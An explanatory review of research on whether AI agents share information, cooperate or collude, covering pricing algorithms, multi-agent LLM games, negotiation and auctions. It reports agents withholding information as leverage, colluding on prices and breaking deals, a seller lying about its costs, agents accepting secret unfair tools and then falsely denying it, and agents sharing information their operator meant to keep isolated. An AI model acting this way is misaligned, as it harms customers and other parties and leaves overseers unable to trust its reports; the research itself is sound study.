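*Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) finds that even simpler methods can produce high prices. Its sellers have no way to punish rivals, and they only estimate demand with a faulty model and then choose the price that looks best.

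The effect depends on the setting, though. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) reviews studies that found high prices when similar sellers gradually stopped experimenting, and others that found collusion fragile. In *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025), sellers also bid for advertising. Cooperation there includes bidding less, which lowers their costs, and the prices they learn to set can be below the competitive level.

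### Why the two findings are compatible

Independent learners end up defecting if they keep comparing defection with cooperation. In the naive-learner experiments with exact updates, each agent calculates how every small change in its strategy would affect its payoff, so it always detects the gain from defecting.

The pricing algorithms get profit feedback only for the prices they charge. Once they stop experimenting, their estimates for other prices go out of date, because those estimates come from early in training, when the rival was behaving differently. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2024) showed that short-sighted learners set competitive prices if they also update their estimates for the prices they didn't charge. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) likewise attributes the high prices in this kind of comparison to statistical mistakes caused by partial feedback.

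The pricing algorithms thus keep prices high because they fail to find a profitable deviation, whereas cooperation in the shaping experiments depends on how the agents respond to each other. Swapping partners helps distinguish the two cases. Lee and colleagues' agents cooperated with versions from other training runs, but the pricing algorithms lost 80% of their coordination when their partners were swapped.

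Agents that learn whether to share forecasts could get stuck in the same way as the pricing algorithms. Monthly swings in profit make the small gain from withholding hard to detect, so two agents that stop experimenting after a few dozen months could settle on sharing or withholding largely by luck. If they settle on sharing, their operators shouldn't expect the sharing to survive a change of partner or a new round of training.

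## Do language-model agents share what they know?

The agents in the learning experiments started without habits and learned from their payoffs. A language model already has habits from its training, and its operator usually states its goal in words, so payoffs alone may predict its behaviour poorly. The simplest test is a game in which sharing doesn't reduce the sender's payoff (c = 0). An agent that maximises only its own payoff would be indifferent to sharing in this game, so an instruction to help the group should be enough to make it share.

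### Ten agents with nothing to lose

Yadav, Black and Sourbut built such a game for *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*. Ten copies of one model play colleagues at a company for 20 rounds. There are 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget or a region's sales, and each agent starts with some that no other agent has. An agent always has two tasks, each requiring four particular pieces. It earns $10,000 for every task it submits and then gets a new one.

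A public directory shows which agent holds each piece of information. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks, all without limit or charge. Senders keep a copy of whatever they send. An agent can also send a false value, which halves what the recipient earns from the task but doesn't affect the sender. The prompt instructs every agent to maximise the whole system's revenue and cooperate with the others.

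A task needs four pieces, so each one is worth about $2,500 to its recipient. The benefit b is therefore about $2,500 and the cost c is 0, and an agent that follows its instructions should answer every request.

The best policy is to request every missing piece, answer every request and submit each task as soon as it is ready. An agent that requests pieces in one round can submit the task in the next, so ten agents with two tasks each can finish 20 tasks every two rounds, or 200 in all. A program that followed this policy averaged 204 tasks, which serves as the ceiling.

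Yadav and colleagues ran eight models from 2025, five times each. The table shows the tasks completed as a percentage of the ceiling, first with the agents doing everything themselves and then with one side of the exchange automated.

| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 |
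| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 70 | 75 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 86 | 26 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 |

OpenAI's o3 completed a third as many tasks as the weaker o3-mini, which shows that a more capable model can do much worse. Yadav and colleagues conclude that capability doesn't predict cooperation, because the correlation between tasks completed and a public ranking of the models was only 0.16. But with only eight models, the true correlation could be anything from strongly negative to strongly positive.

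The ranking changed little when the game lasted 30 rounds, although o3 rose to 25% of the ceiling. Doubling the number of agents sharply reduced some models' performance. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 46% to 20%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro fell only from 79% to 73%.

### Unwilling or unable?

An agent may complete few tasks because its colleagues withhold information, or because it forgets to request pieces or submit finished work. Yadav and colleagues separated these causes by automating one side of the exchange at a time. With automated requests, the system requests every missing piece from every listed holder, and the agents decide whether to answer. With automated replies, the system answers every request truthfully, and the agents only have to request pieces and submit their work.

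Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 86% with automated requests but only 26% with automated replies, so it answers requests well but is poor at making them. o3 showed the reverse pattern, reaching 95% with automated replies and 15% with automated requests. Yadav and colleagues conclude that o3, GPT-5-mini and o3-mini can do the work but withhold information.

The o3-mini model reached 50% of the ceiling when it made its own requests and 17% when the system made them. Unwillingness to share could explain a low score in both versions, but not why the score was so much lower when the system did that work for it.

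o3-mini also answered a smaller share of requests (76.5%, down from 94.6%) and submitted a smaller share of its ready tasks (61%, down from 95%). It may have lost track of its own work among the incoming requests, since messages per completed task rose from 4.4 to 23.3. The drop in submissions isn't a case of withholding, because an agent with a ready task already has all four pieces and only has to submit it. GPT-5-mini's score also halved, even though it answered a larger share of requests (65%, up from 45%).

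The response rate is also an imperfect measure of willingness to share, because when several agents hold a piece of information, the system asks all of them, although one reply is enough. Even the program with the ideal policy answered only 85% of requests in the game with 20 agents. The paper gives two response rates for o3-mini without automation, 94.6% in the main results and 70.5% in the comparison of game lengths. If the lower figure is right, o3-mini's response rate rose when requests were automatic.

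A high score with automated requests is good evidence that a model shares, since Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't have reached 99% without sharing. A low score is harder to interpret because agents that share may still have trouble handling messages or submitting their tasks. Automating submission as well would better test whether agents are willing to share.

### What the agents wrote about sharing

Each agent also wrote a private note about its strategy every round. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these notes for set phrases. They counted a note as "hard defection" if it mentioned withholding information, gaining leverage or putting the agent's own tasks first. They left out phrases such as "wait for replies", which an agent could write without intending to defect.

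By this count, 39.3% of o3's notes contained hard defection, compared with 8.1% for GPT-5-mini, 2.7% for DeepSeek-R1 and at most 0.3% for the other models. One of o3's notes reads, "Q50 (value 100) will be a great bargaining chip." Gemini 2.5 Pro's notes instead describe answering requests first to build goodwill.

Only 0.1% of o3-mini's notes mentioned withholding, even though they came from runs in which it did badly, completing an average of 27 tasks instead of its usual 103. Together with the unsubmitted tasks, this makes it more likely that o3-mini was overloaded than that it was unwilling to share.

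Searching for phrases can't distinguish a plan from a passing remark, and a model's stated reasons may not be what caused its choice. But o3's notes fit its behaviour. It answered about 60% of requests whether or not the system automated the requests, and it performed almost perfectly when it had none to answer.

### Three remedies

Yadav and colleagues tried three changes to the original game:

- An explicit protocol told agents to request everything they needed, send what others requested and submit tasks immediately.
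- A bonus paid the sender $1,000, a tenth of a task's value, for each piece it truthfully shared.
- A version with less information hid the other agents' revenues, the public system messages and the agent's own earlier notes.

The table shows the average number of tasks completed, with the change from the original game in brackets.

| Model | Original | Protocol | Bonus | Scores hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
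| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 165 (+2%) | 163 (+1%) | 162 (+0.5%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 (+6%) | 126 (−5%) | 112 (−15%) |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 (+25%) | 123 (+20%) | 133 (+29%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 (+78%) | 137 (+47%) | 118 (+26%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 157 (+99%) | 137 (+74%) | 117 (+49%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 75 (+21%) | 68 (+10%) | 64 (+4%) |
| o3 | 34 | 63 (+83%) | 100 (+191%) | 42 (+22%) |
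| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 19 (+64%) | 14 (+20%) | 25 (+114%) |

The bonus nearly tripled o3's output, but only to half the ceiling. The protocol brought DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5-mini to about 80% of the ceiling. GPT-4.1-mini's large percentage gains amount to a few tasks. Claude Sonnet 4's 15% loss may be partly chance, since the average of 112 tasks is uncertain by about 22 either way.

Yadav and colleagues pair protocols with models that struggle to carry out the work, and bonuses with models that won't share. The results fit this pairing only loosely. The automation experiment placed GPT-5-mini among the unwilling models, but it gained more from the protocol than from the bonus. One step of the protocol requires agents to send what others request, so the protocol can also change their willingness to share. GPT-4.1-mini, the least able of the eight models, still reached less than a tenth of the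 ceiling with the protocol.

### Why withhold something that costs nothing to share?

One possible motive for withholding information is the wish to earn more than the other agents. Sending a piece worth $2,500 raises the average revenue of the other nine agents by $278, so for an agent that wants to beat that average, c is effectively 278 instead of 0. The prompt may encourage agents to compare themselves, because it lists every agent's revenue and marks the recipient's own.

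GPT-5-mini shows some signs of trying to stay ahead of other models. It answered 58% of requests when scores were hidden and 45% when they were visible. In an experiment in *neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues, 2025), it could choose 5 points for itself and 7 for another model, or 4 for itself and 2 for the other. It chose the second option and explained that the first would leave it behind. However, the prompt described a scored evaluation, which invites comparison. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also chose the second option, but one of the reasons it gave was that both models would gain, so the choice alone doesn't reveal the motive.

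Relative payoff explains o3's behavior less well. When the scores were hidden, o3 answered 51% of requests, down from 60%. This isn't conclusive, because the change that hid the scores also removed the agents' earlier notes and the system messages. Hiding only the scores would be a better test.

A habit of bargaining better explains o3's behavior. Its notes used market terms such as "leverage" and "trade" 27 times per thousand words, compared with 0.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Bargaining is sensible in many real exchanges, and in the jacket market a quid pro quo rule makes sharing worthwhile. But when all ten agents wait for an offer before they send anything, they waste rounds in which they could have finished tasks. The prompt mentions revenue and shows everyone's earnings in dollars, which could have led a model prone to bargaining to treat the game as a market, although Yadav and colleagues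 say the game contained no market or financial framing.

The success of the bonus doesn't show why agents withhold information without it. The $1,000 bonus is more than the $278 that an agent loses relative to the average, so it would persuade an agent that wants to be ahead as well as one that is indifferent. It also gives a bargainer something in return for each piece of information. Even with the bonus, o3 answered only 69% of requests. Some of the unanswered requests may have been duplicates, which earned nothing, but o3 probably also passed up some bonuses.

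No single motive seems to explain the behavior of all three models. The evidence suggests that o3 was bargaining, GPT-5-mini was possibly pursuing relative payoff, and o3-mini mostly had trouble keeping up.

### When nobody knows what to ask for

Agents in that game had a directory showing exactly whom to ask. In many groups, no one knows that a colleague holds an important fact, and the colleague may not realise that it is important or that the others lack it. Seller A might never warn B about the faulty zips, even though A would gain from doing so, because it doesn't occur to A that B hasn't heard.

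Anthropic tested this on newer models in August 2026. Groups of four agents chose between two options, for example in hiring or in buying a property. The facts that all four agents knew supported the worse option, while facts that were each known to only one agent showed that the other was better. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 chose the better option in about 85% of 400 trials. Groups of Anthropic's other models did so in only 17% to 36%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. A single agent with all the facts chose the better option almost every time.

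No agent in these groups gained by withholding information. In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) built 65 tasks of the same kind to test whether agents fail to share such facts or fail to use them. In one task, four agents choose an evacuation route. One knows that the river is just below a bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Neither fact rules out the bridge on its own, so neither agent has an obvious reason to warn the others.

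Across 15 models, mostly from 2025, groups got 30.1% of the tasks right, compared with 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts. Li and colleagues then made every agent disclose everything at the start on 18 of the tasks. Accuracy rose from 4% to 93% for GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 98% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. These agents could use the facts once someone had stated them, so the problem was that they hadn't been sharing them.

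GPT-4.1 agents told to share everything reached 47% on three tasks, compared with 73% for a single agent with all the facts. A short procedure that required the agents to share facts worked much better. For two rounds, each agent named one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong. The agents then weighed the evidence and voted. On the 18 tasks, this raised GPT-4.1's score from 4% to 80%.

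An operator who sees only that an agent didn't share information can't tell this kind of omission from deliberate withholding. A bonus for answering requests wouldn't help, because no one asks for the information.

### Identical agents in repeated games

Anthropic also had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk. They all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their rewards. Anthropic gives no figures for this game but attributes the result to the agents' similarity, since copies of one model in the same situation tend to make the same choice. In another experiment, agents that shared a limited job queue all began checking it about 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

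If both jacket sellers ran on the same model, they would probably both share, earning 13 each in the original table, or both withhold, earning 10 each. Two agents that knew this could choose to share, because neither could expect to withhold while the other shared. But Anthropic's result is a warning that similar agents can just as easily all defect at once. Anthropic expects more variety outside the laboratory, where agents have different backgrounds and come from different companies.

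Communication had a better effect in the prisoner's dilemma studied in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026), where each move had a 10% chance of being reversed by accident. Without messages, one agent would retaliate just as the other returned to cooperation. When agents could announce their next move, those simply maximising their payoff became more likely to return to cooperation after mutual defection (22%, up from 9%). These agents broke only about 1% of their promises to cooperate.

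When Tirapongprasert and colleagues told an agent to deceive, it broke 84% of its promises. In a four-player game about maintaining a shared resource, a deceptive agent playing with three benevolent ones earned 7.1 points a round when the agents could exchange messages and 3.8 when they could not. The study appeared in November 2026 but used Gemma 3 12B, a small model from 2025, so differences between the models, as well as between the games, may explain the contrast with Anthropic's result.

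How often agents cooperate can depend heavily on the model used. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models and found cooperation rates in the prisoner's dilemma from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The identity of a model's developer predicted its cooperation rate better than the model's size or reasoning ability did. Across four newer models and different prompts, *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 model-prompt combinations.

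Affonso also found that cooperation can change quickly between model generations. Among OpenAI's small models it fell from 50.3% to 1.5%, and among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. The 2025 rankings of which models share information may therefore be a poor guide to the same companies' current models.

### Agents that learn to bid low together

Yao, Chen and Zhang (April 2026) reported in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* that agents running on Gemini 3.1 Pro moved towards cooperation in a repeated bidding game. Two agents divide a resource in proportion to their bids, and each agent's payoff is twice its share minus its bid. In the Nash equilibrium, each agent bids 0.5, gets half the resource and earns 0.5. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half but earns 0.9.

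In one run, one agent cut its bid to 0.1 and the other to 0.2. The lower bidder got a third of the resource but earned 0.57, more than the 0.5 it had earned before. It kept its bid at 0.1 to encourage the other to follow. Over repeated runs of ten rounds, the agents approached the best joint outcome.

The prompt helped the agents cooperate. It explained that everyone would benefit if all bid lower, suggested bidding low as a signal, and advised punishing an opponent that took advantage. When the prompt instead told agents to consider only the current round, they moved to the Nash equilibrium. When it asked them to maximise their total payoff over all rounds without this advice, they changed their behaviour slowly, and the result depended on their first moves. The experiment therefore shows that the agents can carry out a cooperative strategy, but not that they would find one without help.

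Yao and colleagues also tested a quantity game with the same payoffs as two sellers of identical goods facing a demand of 15. The agents started at the Nash equilibrium of 5 units each and reached 3.75 each by round 5, which raised each agent's payoff from 25 to about 28. When the researchers made one agent raise its quantity, the other retaliated, then returned to 3.75 after the first lowered its quantity. Near the end of the ten rounds, an agent raised its quantity again, as the theory of games with a known end predicts. Cooperation failed among several agents that could see only the group's total, although an agent needs only that total to work out its payoff.

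For sellers, this kind of cooperation is collusion, and it doesn't show that the same agents would share useful information.

### Testing agents' traits instead

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argues that results from the prisoner's dilemma and similar games are weak evidence of how deployed agents will behave. The games are far simpler than real interactions. Models also respond strongly to wording, and these famous games are probably in their training data. An agent may cooperate only because it is bad at pursuing its own goal, and its cooperation would then give false reassurance about more capable agents. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test.

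Affonso disguised the moves as options J and F but kept the textbook payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, which a model could easily recognise. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) measures the effect of presentation by keeping the same game and varying the agents' personas, the wording of the instructions and the format of their memory. However, its program records a defection if a model twice gives an answer it can't read, so a formatting mistake is counted as a refusal to cooperate.

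The Foundation's complaint that models aren't strategic enough has weakened since it was made. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in every round up to the ninth and never in the last, when the other player could no longer punish it for defecting. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. This could reflect a stable preference for cooperation or a failure to reason about the end of the game, and we can't tell which from the cooperation rate.

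The Foundation proposes testing separately whether agents have positional preferences, such as wanting to end up ahead of others, and whether they can share or protect private information, keep commitments that have become disadvantageous, and judge whom to trust. Researchers would measure each property with many different tasks and separately study how it affects the outcome when agents interact.

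For an agent selling jackets, such tests might check whether it gives up profit to beat a rival, whether it sends a promised forecast when withholding it would pay more, and whether it can keep track of many requests at once. The results would help distinguish between the explanations for the behavior of o3, GPT-5-mini and o3-mini, which a single total of completed tasks cannot do. The Foundation acknowledges that a list of properties may omit or misdescribe something important. It would therefore keep simulated games, in which researchers would predict how agents with known properties should behave together and then check whether they do.

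## Does more sharing give better results, and for whom?

An agent that learns what another agent wants can propose a deal that suits both, or claim a larger share of a deal they would have made anyway. Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, give the example of a buyer who urgently needs a web address for a product launch. If the buyer mentioned the deadline, the two could agree on a fast transfer, since the seller may want a quick sale too. But the seller could also hold out for a higher price. Sharing the deadline could therefore benefit both sides, but only the buyer would risk paying more. *The Information Dilemma in Negotiations* calls this problem the information dilemma.

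### Finding a deal and claiming more of it

Suppose the two jacket sellers swap stock. A has three blue jackets and one red one, and B has one blue and three red. A earns $45 for each blue jacket it sells and $55 for each red one, while B earns $95 for each blue jacket and $5 for each red one. The table compares two possible swaps.

| Swap | A's gain | B's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three blue for three red | 30 | 270 | 300 |
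| One blue for three red | 120 | 80 | 200 |

If A knows only that B prefers blue jackets, it can tell that an even swap would suit them both, but not whether B would give up three red jackets for one blue one. If A knows B's exact values, it can see that B would still gain $80 from the three-for-one swap, so A has a reason to insist on it. No money changes hands, so A can claim more only by keeping blue jackets that B would sell for twice as much. A gains $90 this way, and B loses $190.

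### Ten models in three markets

Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, measured both effects in ten language models, which they instructed to maximise their own gains. In most of the experiments, copies of one model dealt with each other in one of three settings:

- **Trade.** Two agents swapped goods, as in the jacket example, and could exchange up to eight messages. Each model played 90 such markets at each level of information.
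- **Bargaining.** A buyer and a seller took turns to propose a price for a single item.
- **Double auction.** Three buyers and three sellers each named a price once, without seeing the others' prices. The auction paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, then the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. A pair traded at the midpoint if the bid was at least as high as the asking price.

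Erdogan and colleagues varied what the prompt revealed about the other agents. At the lowest level, an agent knew only its own values or costs. At the coarse level, it also learned how the other agent ranked the goods, how the buyers' values and sellers' costs ranked in the auction, or, in bargaining, that some price would benefit both agents. At the full level, it learned all the exact numbers. The prompt supplied this information and it was always true, so the experiment tests how agents use shared facts, not whether they would share them.

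Two measures separate the opportunities the agents found from the gains they realised. Realised performance, W, scores the final outcome on a scale from no deal (0%) to the best possible outcome (100%). Candidate quality, Q, scores the best offer either agent made on the same scale, counting only offers that would have left neither agent worse off. In the auction, Q is what the agents would have gained if every pair that could profit had traded, regardless of the prices they named. The difference, L = Q − W, is the value the agents found but failed to realise. If A or B proposed the even swap but they settled on one blue jacket for three red, Q would be 100%, W would be 67% and L would be 33 percentage points.

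The table gives W for some of the models, as a percentage of the maximum gains.

| Setting | Model | Coarse information | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | GPT-6 Sol | 97.7 | 90.8 |
| Trade | GPT-5.1 | 97.2 | 88.4 |
| Trade | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.1 | 85.6 |
| Trade | GPT-6 Luna | 68.9 | 79.0 |
| Auction | GPT-5.1 | 98.9 | 91.0 |
| Auction | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6 | 92.0 |
| Auction | Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6 | 64.1 |
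| Auction | Grok 4.7 | 97.4 | 62.1 |

In trade, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-5.1 got almost all the available gains when they knew only each other's rankings, so exact values could hardly help them find better swaps. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Luna missed about 30% of the gains with rankings alone, and exact values helped them get some of what they had missed.

Exact values also encouraged agents to claim more. Erdogan and colleagues call a counteroffer extractive if it raises the proposer's gain but lowers the total compared with the previous offer. In markets where the second agent to speak had more room to make such counteroffers, GPT-6 Sol's rose from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation. The second agent's gain rose by 11.1 percentage points of the maximum total, and the first agent's fell by 22.5 points. In the same markets, Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3 used the extra information in a way that left both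 agents better off.

With full information, GPT-6 Luna made more extractive offers but still achieved higher total gains, because better proposals more than made up for the harder bargaining.

Full information helped more when good swaps were harder to find. With ten kinds of goods instead of two, it improved the best offers of all ten models and the final outcomes of nine. Full information had hurt GPT-5.1 in the simpler market, but here it raised the model's result from 63.8% to 80.4%.

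Agents can also find good swaps by talking. In a small set of two-good markets, raising the limit from two messages to twelve increased GPT-5.1's result by 30.6 points when the agents knew only their own values, but by 2.8 points when they knew everything.

### Dividing a fixed gain

In bargaining, any agreed price produces the same total gain, so Erdogan and colleagues scored how evenly the agents divided it. If the seller gets a share s of the gain, the score is 4s(1 − s). An even split scores 1, a 90–10 split scores 0.36, and no agreement scores 0.

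Full information could make agreement more likely and the division less equal. When GPT-5.1 agents had four messages, full information raised their agreement rate from 70% to 93% but lowered the average score of their agreements from 0.84 to 0.24, about the score of a 94–6 split.

The agent that went first gained most from fuller information. With two messages, one agent names a price and the other can only accept or reject it. If the first agent knows the other's limit, it can name a price just inside that limit. GPT-5.1 sellers that went first received 69% of the gain with coarse information and 97% with full information. When the buyer went first, the seller's share fell from 27% to 0.4%.

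Longer conversations weakened this advantage because the other agent could make a counteroffer. Among GPT-6 Sol's agreements with full information, the average score rose from 0.06 with two messages to 0.83 with six. At six messages, full information improved the overall score for seven of the ten models. One exception was Grok 4.7, whose agents always reached an agreement but whose sellers still took 98.7% when they went first.

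The effect of full information also depended on the gap between the buyer's value and the seller's cost. Erdogan and colleagues paired four of the models with one another, and full information helped every pair when the gap was small. In those cases, agents that didn't know each other's limits often failed to agree on a price. When the gap was large, all three pairs that included GPT-5.1 did worse with full information.

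An agent can lose a small gain by lying about its costs when the other agent can't check them, as happened in one failed negotiation. The item was worth 26.6 to a GPT-5.1 buyer and would cost a Claude Sonnet 5 seller 22.4, but neither knew the other's number. The buyer offered 25. The seller worked out in its private notes that this would earn it 2.6, then told the buyer that 25 was below its cost and asked for 34. It later refused 26 as well, so neither agent gained anything.

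### Prices that rule out a good trade

The auction had the largest losses, and nine of the ten models did worse with full information. The agents could name a price only once, so they couldn't correct an excessive demand.

Suppose a jacket is worth $80 to a buyer and costs a seller $40. If the buyer knows the cost, it may bid $50 to get most of the $40 gain. If the seller knows the buyer's value, it may ask $70 for the same reason. If both do this, the bid is below the ask, so the auction rejects the trade and neither agent gains anything. Both naming the same price between $40 and $80 would be a Nash equilibrium, but the buyer prefers a low price, the seller prefers a high one, and they can't discuss it.

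For every model, pairing buyers and sellers by their prices would still have allowed more than 99% of the maximum gains. The losses came from pairs in which the seller asked too much or the buyer offered too little. These losses were largest when even the least profitable pair had a large gain to divide. When that gain was small, several models completed more trades with full information.

An agent therefore has an incentive to learn the other side's numbers while keeping its own private. In a smaller auction experiment with four models, the sellers' share of the gains fell when only the buyers were given exact numbers and rose when only the sellers were.

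Exact values can be useful even if the agents bargaining over them never see them. Erdogan and colleagues tested four models, pairing the two traders with a mediator that was another copy of the same model, instructed to maximise their total gains. The mediator proposed a swap, and each trader privately accepted or rejected it. With full information, the mediator came close to the maximum total in markets where direct negotiation worked better with rankings alone. With less information, direct negotiation beat mediation, because the traders could learn from each other's replies and the mediator couldn't.

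The instructions probably encouraged hard bargaining. In trade, the prompt told agents to aim for the most the other was likely to accept, and said that equal gains and quick agreement were not objectives. The models also ran at a low reasoning setting, and with more deliberation they might have foreseen that their auction prices would clash. But the auction result didn't depend on pairing an agent with its own copy, since all six pairs of different models also did worse with full information, by 4.9 to 14.6 points.

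### When customers pay

Everyone affected by those deals took part in them, but the jacket sellers' decisions also affect their customers. A customer's gain is the most they would have paid for a jacket minus what they did pay. For the market with g = 0.5, the table compares sharing forecasts with mutual withholding. It also compares ordinary competition, in which each seller stocks 40 jackets, with an agreement to cut that to about 33.

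| What A and B do | Change for the two sellers together | Change for customers |
|---|---|---|
| Share forecasts, then choose quantities | +14 | +23 |
| Share forecasts, then choose prices | +43 | −49 |
| Agree to cut stock | +133 | −733 |

When the sellers share forecasts, customers find more jackets in busy months if the sellers choose quantities, but pay more in those months if the sellers choose prices. Even an honest exchange of forecasts can therefore hurt customers. The agreement to cut stock is far worse, because customers lose more than five times what the sellers gain.

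Language-model agents readily make such agreements. Anthropic had three to eight agents compete on price in a game and told each to maximise its own profit. All paid the same wholesale price. With a private channel, they began to collude almost at once. One argued in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. Equal prices alone don't prove collusion, since sellers with the same costs would also charge the same price under fierce competition. Anthropic gives no figure for how far prices stayed above cost, which is what matters to customers.

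Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, measured the gap between prices and costs. The sellers offered identical goods, and the cheapest won all the customers, so the competitive price was close to cost. Agents that set a price every period after reading the full market history, including their rival's prices, could keep prices above that level. Agents that saw summaries of their own past profits and revised their plan only occasionally moved towards the competitive price.

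This suggests that a public record of rivals' prices can help agents keep prices high, much as private conversation does. But the two set-ups also differed in how often the agents decided and in the format of their answers, so the visible prices may not explain the whole difference. Unlike the simple pricing algorithms that stopped experimenting too early, these agents sometimes passed up a profitable price cut because they expected it to lower their rival's future prices.

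Using different models doesn't necessarily protect customers. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) found that some models colluded more readily than others, but mixing models did not in itself reduce collusion. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a larger model could set a high price that a smaller one then followed.

Evidence is mixed on whether instructions can prevent collusion. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* reports that pairs of patient agents raised prices by 22% with DeepSeek-R1 and by 57% with GPT-5-mini, but that prices fell when the prompt told the GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found that warnings often failed to prevent collusion when it was still profitable and nothing in the market enforced the rule against it.

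Agents can also break these agreements for their own benefit. In an August 2026 round of Andon Labs' vending-machine simulation, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). The model defected against the other sellers, but customers got a lower price.

### Secret help for two players out of four

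Two agents can also share information to gain an advantage over others. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents in four-player games either a secret channel to one other player or secret hints for the pair. An agent that accepted chose a partner, and the tool worked only if the partner accepted too. In the basic version of the offer, agents were told that the tool was secret and unfair to the other players. Ten of twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time.

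In one bluffing game, players laid cards face down and claimed that they matched a target card. Only the next player could challenge a claim. About 80% of the secret messages revealed the sender's hand, and 74% included a promise not to challenge the partner. Colluding players cut their challenges from 98% of opportunities to 31%, and their average score rose from 10 to 32 points a game.

In the other game, players gathered apples and had to keep a shared river clean so more apples would grow. After two players formed a secret alliance, the scores of the other two largely stopped rising. On a scale where 1 means equal scores, equality was 0.94 without the tools and 0.67 with the secret channel. These games used four small models, so they don't show how well current models would exploit a secret alliance.

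Zeng and Rudzicz tested whether newer models would accept the tools. They compared the openly unfair offer with a neutral one that described the same private access without calling it unfair. The table shows how often each model accepted, in percent.

| Model | Channel, called unfair | Channel, neutral wording | Hints, called unfair | Hints, neutral wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 100 | 68 | 100 |
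| GPT-5.5 | 10 | 100 | 28 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

A model could reasonably assume that a neutrally described tool is part of the game, especially a game about bluffing. Zeng and Rudzicz tested whether two older models that had refused the openly unfair offers would accept any neutrally described tool. The models accepted harmless analysis and guidance tools 0% to 37% of the time, and the secret tools 49% to 100% of the time. So they were choosing the secret advantage, although they may still have thought the rules allowed it. A real competitor proposing a secret exchange would have no reason to call it unfair.

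Asking an agent afterwards may not reveal what it did. Zeng and Rudzicz had the newer models report on tools they had already accepted. Across 456 reports about secret tools, the models falsely denied accepting them 72 times, nearly always when the observer couldn't check the record. Claude Opus 5 never made a false denial, while Claude Sonnet 5 made one every time the observer could see only its report. But Sonnet 5 also often denied accepting fair tools, so its denials weren't specific to collusion.

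### Forty-five agents with one task

When agents have a common task, no agent is worse off when another learns what it has found. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instruction to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. Anthropic compared them with agents that worked alone on sections of code assigned in advance.

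With Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws and the separate agents found 21. The group also processed 27 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), compared with 6.5 million for the separate agents. The group still found more flaws per million tokens, about ten compared with three.

Most of this difference came from where the agents looked. Anthropic had confined the separate agents to the core code, and about half of the group's findings were outside it. Within the core code, the cost per finding was similar. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets of results, so the group and the separate agents each found many that the other missed.

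The agents in the group built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. Sharing may have helped them do this, but they were also free to choose where to search. A third group with the same freedom but no forum would show how much the sharing contributed.

However, agents that cooperate closely don't necessarily serve their operator. The AI-testing group METR reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI agents shared information in July 2026 even though the company had meant to keep them isolated, and that some put their own tasks at risk by doing so.

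## What can a designer change so that agents share?

The right change depends on whether an agent withholds information because it can't handle the exchange, has nothing to gain by helping, or does better by staying silent. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested a protocol, a bonus and hidden scores, and each helped some models far more than others.

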